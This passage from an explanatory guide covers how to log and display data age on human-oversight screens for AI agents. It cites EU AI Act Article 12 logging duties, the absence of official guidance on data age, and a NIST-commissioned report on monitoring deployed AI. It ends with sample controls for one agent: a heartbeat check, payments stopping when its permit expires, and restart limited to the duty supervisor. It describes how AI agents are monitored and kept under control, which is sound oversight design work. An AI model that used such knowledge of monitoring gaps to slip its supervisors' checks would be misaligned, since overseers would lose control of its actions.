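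The company should record each displayed value, its age and any warning alongside the logs that Article 12 requires. Otherwise, an investigator cannot tell whether the supervisor ignored a warning or never received one. The company must keep the Article 12 logs for at least six months, which is longer than the 90 days TOP-010 requires for grid companies' operator logs.

Official guidance does not yet address the age of data on an oversight screen. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes two sets of draft guidelines from the European Commission, one on which systems are high-risk and one on transparency duties under Article 50. Neither topic includes data age. Harmonised standards could be more specific, and following one gives a provider a legal presumption that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards on logging and human oversight were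 unfinished when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. Designers should look for published versions before the rules start to apply, and meanwhile set limits on data age based on their own decisions.

### What NIST found about monitoring deployed AI

US guidance is even less specific. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the standards institute NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. It sets no requirements and gives no rule for late or missing data. It discusses telemetry, the data a system sends about its own operation, mainly as underused evidence of how people use AI.

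Some of the findings do apply to dashboards. Participants had trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many machines. Rao and colleagues also cite work showing that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. The twelve rows on the supervisor's page therefore always describe slightly different moments, which is a good reason to show how old each row's data is.

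Participants also asked how often to monitor, whether "continuous" monitoring is really continuous, and who can act when it finds a problem. One said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. A company can answer these questions for its own agents without waiting for a standard. For agent 5, it could write that software checks for a heartbeat every 10 seconds, payments stop when the permit expires, and only the supervisor on duty may restart them.
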